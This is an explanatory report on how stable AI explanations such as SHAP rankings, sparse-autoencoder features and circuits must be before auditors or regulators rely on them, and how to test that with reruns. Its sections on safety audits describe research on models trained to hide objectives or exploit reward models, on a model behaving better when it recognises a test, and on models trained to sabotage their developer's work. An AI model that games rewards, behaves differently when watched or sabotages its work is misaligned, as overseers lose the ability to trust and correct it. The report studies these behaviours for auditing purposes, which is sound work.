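A company that can rerun an explanation can choose which result to file. Suppose a lender would rather not show that age influenced a refusal, and age is among the top three columns in 80% of SHAP runs. The probability that at least one of n runs leaves age out of the top three is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one run and 89% for ten. The filed list would be a genuine result of a standard method, and an auditor who saw only that list would have no sign that the other nine runs existed.

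Changing the analysis settings gives a company even more choice. In Mahale's study, the two most common claims contradicted each other and came from 41.1% and 28.5% of the specifications that produced a claim. A company that tried five of these specifications at random would have a 93% chance of finding the first claim at least once, an 81% chance of finding the second, and a 74% chance of finding both, in which case it could file whichever it preferred.

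The least common claim, early layers with a moderate number of components, came from only 0.48% of the specifications, but a company that tried 100 specifications would still have a 38% chance of finding it. Every specification in the study used settings from published software, so the company could defend its choice as normal practice.

An analyst can report selectively without being dishonest, by stopping at the first result that makes sense and treating the earlier ones as failed attempts. Psychologists have documented how such undisclosed choices can make almost any result look significant, and Mahale draws on their methods. To avoid selective reporting in the study itself, Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, wrote abstracts for both possible outcomes and kept a dated log of any departures from the plan.

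EU rules give authorities some ways to ask for the unreported runs. Annex IV requires test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed, from a provider's validation and testing. Reruns of an explanation may not count, because the annex refers to tests of accuracy, robustness, discriminatory effects and compliance with other requirements. A direct request for the reruns would be clearer. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to its information requests can lead to fines. Asking for every run, not only an explanation, makes it riskier for a provider to hide the unfavourable ones.

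### What reruns cost in computing

Hwang and colleagues report that one SHAP configuration on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre graphics chip. The run explained 9,000 cases, using 100 background rows and 1,024 combinations of columns for each, or about 920 million model evaluations in total. Five runs would take about 120 hours.

The cost per case is small:

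| Explanations | Approximate time on one chip |
|---|---|
| One applicant, one run | 10 seconds |
| One applicant, five runs | 48 seconds |
| 200 applicants, five runs each | 2.7 hours |
| 9,000 applicants, five runs each | 5 days |
| 9,000 applicants, one run with 1,600 background rows | 16 days |

These times hold if the work grows in proportion to the number of cases, runs and background rows. An auditor could rerun the explanations for a random sample of 200 refusals in an afternoon, and a lender could run SHAP five times before sending each notice. The time needed is a better reason for not rerunning a whole portfolio than for relying on a single run in one person's case.

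Other explanations take far more computation to repeat. Paulo and Belrose trained each of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens, so training nine would take 72 billion tokens and training 59 would take 472 billion, and their language model was much smaller than those now in use. Averaging over retrained models can require about ten to more than a hundred models, which is practical for boosted trees but not for a large language model. An outside auditor of a large language model will often have to limit the claim to the saved version of the model.

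### Internal evidence in safety audits

AI developers have also used SAE features to look for dangerous behaviour in language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know about this goal, to investigate the model. Three teams uncovered the goal, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

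The result is good evidence that SAEs can help in an audit. Several methods pointed to the same answer, and the researchers could check it because they had created the problem. The result gives much less reason to trust an ordinary audit that finds nothing, because in that case nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find.

Anthropic used SAE features to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, and published the results in September 2025 in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The researchers were concerned that the model might behave well because it recognised it was being tested. They identified features that had become more active during training and were associated with fake or suspicious scenarios, suppressed them and reran safety tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some tests. The researchers also ran random interventions as a control,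 since disturbing a model's activations in any way can change its behaviour.

The control supports the claim that these features affect the model's behaviour, which doesn't depend on finding the same features with another seed. It is harder to conclude that suppressing them removed all of the model's awareness of being tested. An SAE trained with another seed might divide that awareness among other features, some of which the researchers would have left active. The tests could then underestimate how much the model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real.

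### When explanations only suggest what to test

Many researchers would say that instability matters little because explanations only supply hypotheses. An auditor can use an SAE feature or a SHAP list to decide where to look, then test the model's behaviour to check whether the suspicion is correct. Even Song and colleagues accept features from a single run for generating hypotheses.

The reply is a strong answer to the concern about wrong findings. If one run suggests that savings caused Alice's refusal, the lender can enter higher savings, leave the rest of the application unchanged and see whether the model approves it. If a second run suggests credit amount instead, the lender can test that the same way, and both changes can lead to approval. The finding then rests on the model's decisions, which another auditor can reproduce exactly without knowing which seed SHAP used.

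Testing can also produce errors, though. If an auditor tests 20 false hypotheses, and each test has a 5% chance of confirming one by accident, the probability of at least one false confirmation is 64%. Unstable explanations raise this probability by giving the auditor more hypotheses to test. The auditor can reduce the risk by repeating each test that confirms a hypothesis on new cases.

Behavioural tests don't recover missed findings, because nobody tests a hypothesis that no explanation suggested. A company can also still report selectively, by choosing which hypotheses to test and publishing only the reassuring results. An auditor who needs only a few hypotheses to test can manage with fewer reruns, which may reduce computing costs, but the tests themselves take time.

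The reply is also weaker where internal evidence would be most useful. If a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, a behavioural test may lead the auditor to reject a correct hypothesis. Suppressing a feature during the test can help, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessment, but the auditor then relies on an SAE again.

A lender that denies credit must give the applicant an explanation. It can use SHAP to draft the notice and then check each reason by editing the application and rerunning the model, but it still has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. If either raising Alice's savings or reducing her loan would have been enough for approval, the tests show that both mattered but not which mattered more, and the notice can list both.

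## How stable an explanation must be

How stable an explanation must be depends on what an auditor wants to claim and how serious a mistake would be. Researchers have still proposed several general rules. Barez and colleagues warn that thresholds for judging explanations may have no theoretical basis and will need to be calibrated against evidence.

### Five proposed rules

| Rule | What varies | Level required | What a pass cannot show |
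|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit overlap (Méloux and colleagues) | The sample of prompts, over at least 100 bootstrap resamples | Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 | That the circuit survives other settings or matches the model |
| Filing rule (Mahale) | Every choice a competent analyst could defend | Modal share of at least 1 − α, with α = 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 | That the most common claim is true |
| Feature order (Caraker and colleagues) | The trained model, at least five times | z of at least 1.96 | That the next retrained model will keep the order |
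| SAE features (Gerasimov and colleagues) | The SAE's seed | A match in at least 95% of other SAEs | That the language model uses the feature |
| Explanation Reliability Index (Sengupta and colleagues) | Inputs, duplicate columns, model versions, population or time | None | That the explanation is useful or beats chance |

These rules have different purposes. Méloux and colleagues call theirs tentative, and an analyst whose circuit doesn't meet it can still publish the circuit with a caveat. In their bootstrap tests, only GPT-2 small's verb circuit passed, and it had a single edge. Gerasimov and colleagues use their 95% cutoff to sort features for study, not as an audit standard.

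Mahale's filing rule is the only one written for regulators. An analyst lists the defensible settings, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns explanations into claims. The analyst may then file the most common claim if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance. The regulator only has to decide how much agreement to require, not which settings are correct. The most common claim about GPT-2 small had a modal share of 0.41, so it failed at all three tolerances.

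### The Explanation Reliability Index

The index rests on four axioms:

1. A small change to the input should move the explanation by no more than a proportionate amount.
2. If two columns carry the same information, such as savings in euros and in dollars, merging them should not change the explanation.
3. The score should fall as the explanation moves further, and should approach 1 as changes such as model updates become very small.
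4. A slight shift in the population should cause only a slight shift in the average explanation.

Sengupta and colleagues use the formula for their noise score, 1/(1 + Δ), for each kind of change, where Δ is the average distance that the change moves the explanation. They add a separate score for how smoothly explanations change over time. The table shows scores calculated from their distances for a network trained on brain recordings. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

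| Explanation | Input noise | Duplicate column | Time | Model versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Random scores | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Random explanations scored at least as well as both real methods over time and between model versions, so a score of 0.99 is weak evidence until an auditor knows what random explanations would score on the same test. The published SHAP distance of −0.29 between model versions on a physical activity dataset also needs checking, because a distance cannot be negative and the resulting score would be 1.41 on a scale that ends at 1.

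Averaging the component scores into one number can hide a failure. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 average 0.8. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score as well.

### Why the rules are not equivalent

With a modal share of 0.80, two analysts would disagree about a third of the time, even though 80% of specifications lead to the same claim. If the other 20% all lead to one rival claim, the flip rate is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. If they all lead to different claims, the rate is close to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

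| Modal share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | About 10% |
| 0.90 | 18–19% |
| 0.89 | About 20% |
| 0.80 | 32–36% |

Mahale also used a test that treated a flip rate above 0.20 as unstable. A claim needs a modal share of about 0.89 to meet that limit. A claim with a modal share of 0.85 would therefore pass the filing rule at its loosest tolerance but fail the other test in the same study.

Circuit overlap can overstate or understate agreement on claims. Suppose 90% of searches return one circuit and 10% return another with no edges in common. The mean Jaccard index is still 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which passes. Conversely, Mahale's circuits with at least 5,000 edges always led to the same claim, whether or not their edges matched.

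The z-test has a different problem. Because it divides by a standard error, z grows with the number of models M even if the features remain hard to separate. Caraker and colleagues write that a z of at least 1.96 keeps the flip rate at or below about 2.5%, apart from a correction for small samples. But their own formula for the share of retrained models that reverse the order is

Φ(−z/√M)

At z = 1.96, this gives a share of 19% with five models and 35% with 25 models. Keeping the share at 5% would require a z of about 3.7 with five models and 8.2 with 25 models.

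The test suits a claim about the average order over many retrained models. For a claim about the next model, an auditor should use z/√M, which estimates the average difference divided by its standard deviation across models. Caraker and colleagues checked 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. In all 228 pairs where this ratio exceeded 1.96, fewer than 5% of comparisons reversed the order.

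The 95% rule for SAE features applies to one feature at a time. If an auditor's claim depends on ten features that each reappear independently in 95% of SAEs, a second SAE will contain all ten about 60% of the time. A stricter cosine cut-off for matching features also leaves fewer stable features.

### Matching the test to the claim

An auditor should start with the audit claim, list the changes that should not affect it, and measure agreement under those changes.

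| Audit claim | What to vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "Savings were the main reason for this refusal" | SHAP's seed, the sample of background rows and other defensible settings | The model, the application and the stated comparison group |
| "Savings are the main reason for applicants like Alice" | All of the above, and small changes to the application | The model and the comparison group |
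| "This model completes names using these heads" | The prompts, their wording, and the search method and its settings | The language model |
| "This model has no deception feature" | The SAE's seed, size, type and training data | The language model |
| "Retrained versions rely mainly on debt" | The model's training seed and data, as well as SHAP's random draws | The type of model and the training procedure |

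Passing a test for one claim is little evidence for another. If a lender reran SHAP 1,000 times on a saved model and debt ranked first every time, that would be strong evidence about that model's SHAP ranking, but no evidence about the ranking for a model that replaces it. Likewise, a certified radius covers only changes within that radius.

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), which covered 64,800 cases, small changes to the input altered the explanations of older text-classifying models 47% of the time. The rate was 73.4% lower on average for larger text-generating models, or about 12.5%. The paper recommends the larger models to companies that face audits, partly on the interpretation that the EU AI Act requires consistent explanations. Because these results come from changes to the input, they bear on claims about similar texts but don't show whether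 an explanation would stay the same with a new random seed or after the model is retrained.

A claim that a feature is absent needs narrower wording as well as more runs. Even if 100 SAEs all lack a deception feature, the auditor can conclude only that SAEs of this type rarely contain one. No sample of retrained models can prove a claim about every possible version, so the auditor should limit the claim to a share of them, such as "at least 90% of retrained versions".

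### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose an auditor must either file a claim or withhold it. Let W be the cost of filing a wrong claim, H the cost of withholding a right one, and p the probability that the claim is right. Filing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and withholding has an expected cost of pH. Filing is the better choice if

p ≥ W / (W + H)

If a wrong claim is 4 times as bad as a missed one, p must be at least 4/5, or 0.80. If it is 9 or 19 times as bad, p must be at least 0.90 or 0.95, respectively. Mahale's three tolerances therefore make sense for these three ratios, provided that the modal share is a good estimate of p.

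It is really an upper limit. If the possible claims conflict and only one is right, the right claim cannot be more common than the most common claim. A claim from one randomly chosen run therefore has a probability of at most s of being right, where s is the modal share. Let v be the probability that the most common claim is right, estimated by testing the method on models whose workings are already known. If v doesn't depend on s, a claim from one run is right with a probability of at least sv, so a safe rule is

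s ≥ W / [v(W + H)]

The cost ratios in this table are only illustrations:

| Use of the explanation | W/H | Modal share needed if v = 1 | Modal share needed if v = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test next | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Giving the main reason in a credit notice | 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Telling a regulator where a behaviour is located | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Approving a model for a high-risk use | 19 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
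| Ruling out a catastrophic failure | 99 | 0.99 | Impossible |

The last row shows the limit of rerunning an explanation. If a method's most common answer is wrong 5% of the time, the method cannot be 99% reliable even if every run agrees, so an auditor who requires 99% reliability needs another kind of evidence.

In the reruns by Hwang and colleagues, the usual top column came first often enough to meet the table's threshold for a credit notice on German Credit (96–97% of runs), but not on Give Me Some Credit (70%). However, the threshold applies to each applicant, not the dataset's average, and Alice's five runs fall well short of it. The lender can't withhold her notice, so it would have to test the reasons on the model first.

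Mahale's most common claim, with a modal share of 0.41, would be worth filing only if filing a wrong claim did at most about 0.7 times as much harm as missing a correct one. That might be true for a researcher choosing the next experiment, but is hard to imagine for a regulatory filing.

If the disagreement comes from sampling noise, the auditor can average several runs. Each average counts as one run, and s becomes the share of averages that support the claim. Combining results from different settings is less reliable, because the setting analysts choose most often may not be the right one.

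### Vague claims and constant explanations

One objection to any threshold is that auditors can meet it by making vaguer claims. The claim "some parts of this model affect its answers" would have a modal share of 1. But an explanation that is only somewhat vaguer may still miss the threshold. Mahale tested the explanation owed to an affected person in versions with eight, four and two possible answers. The modal share rose from 0.48 to 0.49 and then to 0.73, still below the loosest requirement of 0.80.

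A chance baseline removes much of the advantage of a vague claim. If random explanations support the claim with a probability of s₀, a corrected score is

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

If a model has eight columns, a random ranking would put savings in the top three 37.5% of the time and in the top six 75% of the time. If 80% of SHAP runs support a claim about savings, its corrected score is 0.68 when the claim is that savings is in the top three, but only 0.20 when the claim is that it is in the top six. A claim that every random explanation supports, as with Mahale's largest circuits, has no corrected score, because agreement on it carries no information.

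Constant explanations are harder to catch this way, because a program that always prints "savings" can beat the baseline for random rankings. Sengupta and colleagues tested this by using each explanation to choose inputs for a simple prediction model and measuring R², the share of the variation that the model accounted for. A constant explanation had a perfect stability score over time but an R² of about zero, so a threshold on stability alone would have kept this useless explanation. It would also have rejected a useful gradient-based explanation, which had a stability score of only 0.21 but an R² of 0.87.

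An auditor can detect an explanation that never changes by changing the model. If the lender trains a version without access to savings, an explanation that still ranks savings first has failed. An explanation should change when something relevant to the claim changes, and otherwise stay the same.

### Stable but false explanations

Another objection is that a stability threshold may give official approval to a false explanation. This can happen even with standard methods, as results for SHAP with K-Means backgrounds and for Llama's verb circuits showed.

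The threshold is still useful, although the objection is right that passing it doesn't prove a claim. A claim with a low modal share can be ruled out because, if only one answer is right, most runs must be wrong. A claim with a high modal share still needs a faithfulness test. For Alice, that means changing her savings and seeing how the model's output changes. For a circuit, it means removing the selected components from the model, separately running them alone, and comparing both results with those for the same number of random components. Barez and colleagues recommend these comparisons and treat stability as one of five things to report, alongside faithfulness, completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people.

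Faithfulness tests have sampling error too, and analysts often look at the results before deciding whether to continue. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides confidence limits for tests that intervene on a model's internal parts. These limits remain valid even if the analyst monitors the results, searches for counterexamples or stops early. An auditor could therefore require that the lower confidence limit on faithfulness, not just the average, exceed a stated level.

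### When disagreement is informative

A strict threshold could also discard real information about the model. If one explanation ranks debt first and another ranks loan size first, the model may rely on both. Unstable SAE features can share a region that recurs across seeds. An explanation should also change when the model handles two wordings differently.

This is a good reason to keep unstable results, but not to accept the original claims. The auditor can rewrite a claim to cover only what the runs have in common, such as "debt and loan size together were the main reason". For a group of correlated features, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the group's total attribution and the estimated flip rate within it. If a regulator asks for a full ranking, they suggest replying that forcing one "would be arbitrary and potentially misleading".

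However, rewriting a claim after seeing the results makes it easier for the claim to pass. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical requirements before an analysis so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. An auditor can address both concerns by reporting the failed claim and testing the new wording on new runs.

The disagreement can also be a finding. An auditor may claim that the model uses different components for the two wordings, but that claim needs its own threshold. Explanations for the two wordings should differ by more than repeated explanations of the same wording do.

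### What to report with a threshold

A pass means little unless the auditor also reports what varied, how the results of the runs were turned into claims, the chance baseline and the result of the faithfulness test. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) combines several of these requirements in a checklist for circuits. The checklist requires that a circuit be sufficient and necessary, work on new data, beat a null baseline, and stay the same across seeds or different ways of breaking ties. A sample explanation of a name-completion circuit met most of the requirements but had not been tested for stability across seeds or tie-breaking methods.

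The auditor should also report runs that produced no claim. In Mahale's study, the most common claim came from 41% of the specifications that found an acceptable circuit, but from 20% of all specifications. When all specifications are counted, the most common outcome is no claim. Readers need both percentages because neither is always the right one, since some searches may fail because the acceptance rule was badly chosen.

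Fixing the measure in advance matters as much as fixing the threshold. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that someone who knew the outcomes could erase or reverse an average effect by choosing a small change to the metric used in a control comparison. Random changes of the same size barely mattered. The paper also states, for each finding, what an auditor can infer and which stronger conclusion does not follow. An audit report could do the same for each claim. For example, it could state that finding a stable reason for Alice's refusal does not establish the main reason other applicants were refused.

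An explanation that misses the stability threshold can stay in the audit file under a different label. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) proposes this for reasons that a language model writes to justify an authorization. The record should keep them as text the model produced, not as established evidence of why the system acted, unless the method of generating them passes a stability and provenance test specified in advance. An auditor could likewise keep an unstable SHAP list or circuit as a lead for further tests.

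## Testing whether an explanation meets the threshold

A few matching reruns are weak evidence that an explanation meets the stability threshold a regulator or auditor has chosen. If only 80% of runs support a claim, five runs in a row will still all support it about a third of the time. A convincing test takes more runs, and the tester has to fix the rules before seeing any results.

### A protocol for one claim

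Take the claim that savings were the main reason for Alice's refusal. An auditor could test it like this:

1. Write the audit claim in full, naming the saved model, the application and the comparison group.
2. List the changes that should not alter the claim. Here they are SHAP's random draws, the sample of background rows, and any other settings a competent analyst could defend.
3. Write code that turns each SHAP result into a claim. For example, the code could name the column with the largest score towards refusal. It also needs a rule for ties and crashed runs.
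4. Fix the threshold, the number of runs, the disagreements allowed, the settings and the way of choosing seeds. Store a dated copy that nobody can alter.
5. Carry out all the planned runs once.
6. Report the share of runs that support the claim, with a confidence interval, the number of failed runs, and how often random explanations would support the same claim.

Counting a failed run as a disagreement is the cautious choice, because runs may fail more often under settings whose results would contradict the claim. Replacing failed runs with new ones would hide any such pattern.

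After fixing the plan for the circuit study in advance, Mahale also used a script to recalculate every headline figure from the stored results.

Fixing a seed helps only if the program uses it. Hwang and colleagues found that when SHAP could not try every combination of columns and sampled them instead, the seed for that sampling had no effect. An auditor can check for this by running the program twice with the same seed and comparing the results, which should match.

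### How many reruns are enough

The simplest test compares n fresh, independent runs with the filed claim. The run that produced the claim doesn't count, since it was bound to agree. If the true share of runs that support the claim is no higher than a threshold T, the probability that all n runs agree is at most Tⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs

Tⁿ ≤ 0.05

With T = 0.95, 58 runs give 0.051 and 59 give 0.048, so the auditor needs 59. If the auditor allows one disagreement, the condition becomes

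Tⁿ + n(1 − T)Tⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

which takes 93 runs. Lower thresholds take fewer:

| Agreement to be shown | Runs with no disagreements | Runs with one allowed | Runs with two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation, known as Wilks' formula, to show that a simulated quantity such as a temperature will probably stay below a safety limit. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the formula's popularity to its simplicity and fit with existing regulation. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, recommended 153 simulations rather than the minimum of 59 for one safety program, because the larger sample gave more accurate and repeatable results.

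A larger test also rejects fewer good claims. If 99% of runs support a claim, it passes the 59-run test, which allows no disagreements, only 55% of the time. It passes 76% of the time with 93 runs and one disagreement allowed, and 93% of the time with 153 runs and three allowed.

The auditor has to choose one of these tests in advance. If an auditor plans 59 runs but extends the test to 93 whenever there is one disagreement, a claim with exactly 95% support will pass 7.5% of the time, above the intended limit of 5%. If a company could repeat the 59-run test with new seeds up to ten times, the same claim would have a 39% chance of passing at least once. Pal and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, warned of a related weakness in nuclear safety, where repeating the search for an upper limit can easily give a higher one.

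A failed test still gives the auditor a lower bound on how often runs agree. If 56 of 59 runs agree, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 87% of all runs would agree. That is too low for a 95% threshold but would meet an 80% threshold if the auditor had set it beforehand.

To test a claim about a lender's credit notices in general, the auditor could select 59 notices at random and rerun SHAP once for each. If every rerun gives the same main reason as the notice, then probably at least 95% of the lender's notices would have the same main reason after a rerun. This doesn't show that any particular applicant's reason is stable. The test is also strict. In the German Credit experiment, the top column differed in 4.4% of pairs of runs. A lender with that rate would narrowly meet the threshold but pass the test only 7% of the time.

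### Why ten pairs are not ten observations

Many studies compare every run with every other run, which gives ten pairs for five runs. Hwang and colleagues point out that these pairs are not independent because they share runs. If the result is savings in four runs and credit amount in the fifth, the four pairs that include the fifth run disagree, so one unusual run produces a disagreement rate of 40%.

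With five runs and two possible claims, the measured disagreement rate can only be 0%, 40% or 60%. If 80% of all runs support one claim and 20% support the other, the true rate is 32%. An estimate from five runs then has a standard error of 24 percentage points, compared with 15 for ten independent pairs. Five runs also form ten pairs, but these overlap, so they contain only about as much information as four independent pairs.

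An analyst can calculate an interval for pairwise agreement with the bootstrap, which involves drawing runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculating the agreement, and doing this thousands of times. The analyst should resample runs rather than pairs, because resampling pairs treats them as independent and usually makes the interval too narrow. Mahale resampled the 7,561 specifications that produced a claim, not the 28.6 million pairs they form.

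Resampling causes another problem when there are few runs, because a run drawn twice is paired with itself and always agrees. With n runs, one pair in n is a self-pair on average, which is 20% of pairs for five runs but only 0.01% for 7,561. Mahale found the intervals unusable for groups of two to five specifications and reported those results without intervals. Comparing each fresh run with the filed claim avoids both problems, because each run counts once.

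### Separating the sources of variation

A crossed design, which combines every option for one choice with every option for the others, can help an auditor find out why results vary. If the auditor changes everything at once, they can measure only how much the results vary.

In the invented example below, two analysts search for a circuit, each with their own preferred method. Both use two prompt wordings and two samples, and run each combination with two seeds. Each figure is the percentage of the circuit's edges that are in the model's late layers. A figure above 50% supports the claim that the behaviour is mainly in the late layers.

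| Invented data | Sample 1, two seeds | Sample 2, two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A, original wording | 77, 79 | 76, 72 |
| Analyst A, new wording | 64, 64 | 59, 61 |
| Analyst B, original wording | 47, 45 | 42, 42 |
| Analyst B, new wording | 49, 47 | 45, 43 |

The overall average is 57. Analyst A's runs average 69 and analyst B's average 45, each 12 points away, so the analyst contributes 12² = 144 to the average squared deviation. The same calculation works for the other sources:

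| Source | Averages compared | Contribution | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 69 and 45 | 144 | 83% |
| Wording | 60 and 54 | 9 | 5% |
| Sample | 59 and 55 | 4 | 2% |
| Wording affecting the analysts differently | Changes of −14 and +2 | 16 | 9% |
| Seed | Two runs of the same combination | 1.1 | 1% |

The seed contribution comes from differences within each combination, because seed 1 in analyst A's program is unrelated to seed 1 in analyst B's. The fourth row reflects the new wording's different effects on the two analysts' figures, since it lowers A's by 14 points on average but raises B's by 2.

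All eight of analyst A's runs support the claim, and none of analyst B's do. If A had repeated the search with 59 seeds, the claim would almost certainly have passed, even though B would have rejected it every time. The 59 runs must therefore be independent draws from everything the auditor has listed, including the analysts' choices. Even then, two analysts are too few to show how much a third might differ.

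Unlike random seeds, analysts' choices also have no natural probabilities. Drawing settings at random from a list gives each listed option equal weight, which is only a convention. Mahale therefore treats the intervals as valid only for the chosen set of specifications. The software library also limited that set, because it lacked at least one defensible way of switching edges off. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes wider comparisons easier by putting 13 circuit-search methods into one workflow, although an error in shared software could affect every method.

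Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the breast-cancer data, and each new seed also changed which cases were used for training and which for testing. The order was unstable for 162 pairs of features. When they changed only the seed and kept the training and test cases fixed, the number fell to 102. Readers who saw only the first experiment would have attributed all the instability to the seed, though some of it came from changing the training and test cases.

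### Checking the test on models with known answers

A stability test can't show whether a repeatable claim is right. Researchers can check this by planting a mechanism in a model and seeing whether the explanation method finds it.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides models with known circuits, against which explanations can be tested. Its developers start with a short program, convert it into a language-model network whose circuit they know, and train a second network to keep that circuit while having more natural weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more examples and uses 41 in total. It also notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model, so planted circuits, which are built into a model deliberately, are the best substitute available.

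Even if a method gave the right claim for all 41 planted models, an auditor could be 95% confident only that it is right at least 93% of the time on models of this kind. The evidence is actually weaker than this, because some of the models are related. Methods may also do worse on ordinary models, whose mechanisms may be less tidy.

The test also needs cases with nothing to find, because otherwise a method that always raised an alarm would look perfect. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trains two similar image networks, one with harmful data and one without, and another team tries to identify which is which.

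A model with random weights can also serve as a negative case. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, then scored the descriptions of 100 features from each. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a version that replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

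However, features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those in the trained model became less tied to single words in later layers. An auditor should therefore run the exact measure used to support the audit claim on a randomised model. If agreement is just as high there, it may come from the text or the network's design rather than anything the model learned.

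When a test finds no difference, the report should also state how small a difference the test could have detected. Makou and colleagues do this when they compare circuits for common and rare words. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

### Two teams working separately

A second team that reports its results without having seen the first team's can reveal an assumption that the whole first team shares, which rerunning the first team's code can't do.

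Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams searched for a language model's hidden objective. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's behaviour to its knowledge of supposed flaws in reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 flaws.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data, SAEs allowed | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Model weights and training data, SAEs allowed | 31 | Succeeded |
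| 3 | Model weights and training data, no SAEs | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Over 70 | Failed |

The first two teams started as a single team. When a researcher found the answer after 90 minutes, the organisers separated that person, and anyone who had seen the solution, from the rest. Without the split, team 2's success would not have been independent evidence.

The agreement between the three successful teams is encouraging but doesn't give a reliable success rate. All three found the answer in the training data, where about one document in 10,000 explicitly described the flaws. The training data might not describe a real hidden objective at all. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have released a similar model that other teams can investigate (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

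In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included harmless models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, its developer, and added two versions without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each audit setup, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge the five models. The auditor classified all five correctly, a result that guessing would produce one time in 32. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in single conversations got lost among thousands of others.

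The models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so this was a fairly easy test. It also had only one human auditor, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed.

AI agents make it practical to repeat whole audits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an agent audit each one 16 times with each set of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so a stricter rule would have given lower rates.

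The choice of tool also affected which behaviours the agent found. With ordinary chat, it found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 audits and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60. With summaries from another automated auditor, the figures were 41 and 37. Two teams with different tools could therefore report different problems in the same model without either being wrong.

Blind teams can disagree widely in ordinary data analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did and nine did not, so the modal share was 0.69.

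Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with AI agents on three datasets, and conclusions often reversed between runs. Agents encouraged to search for support for the hypothesis reported finding it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, but those it accepted still disagreed.

An auditor who uses AI agents as a second team should give them neutral instructions and publish the prompts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes an experiment with several rounds that cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents worked alone at first, then received written reviews and saw the five best-rated reports. Only the first round measures independent agreement, so an auditor should record the teams' claims before they exchange anything.

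Teams also need to agree in advance on what they are comparing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about how small networks learn a type of abstract arithmetic. A third paper found both partly right, but their methods were too different for a direct comparison. The proposal is to create a public platform where researchers would share replications, failed attempts and criticism, and use them to develop common guidelines. Failed reruns would then be less likely to go unreported, but the platform does not yet have an active community of users. The proposal also includes a warning against trusting such an audit system before people have tested and refined it.

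### Access, cost and gaming

Nuclear regulation offers one way to divide the work. According to *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a guide from Spain's nuclear regulator (CSN), the regulator sets the accident scenarios, the quantities to calculate and the limits, while the plant's operator chooses the software and runs the calculations. The guide says that different users can get different results, calls this the "user effect", and recommends methods that keep it small.

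For AI explanations, a regulator could similarly set the claim, the threshold and the range of settings, and let the company run the test. But the company should not choose the seeds, because it could try many sets of 59 in private and submit one that passed.

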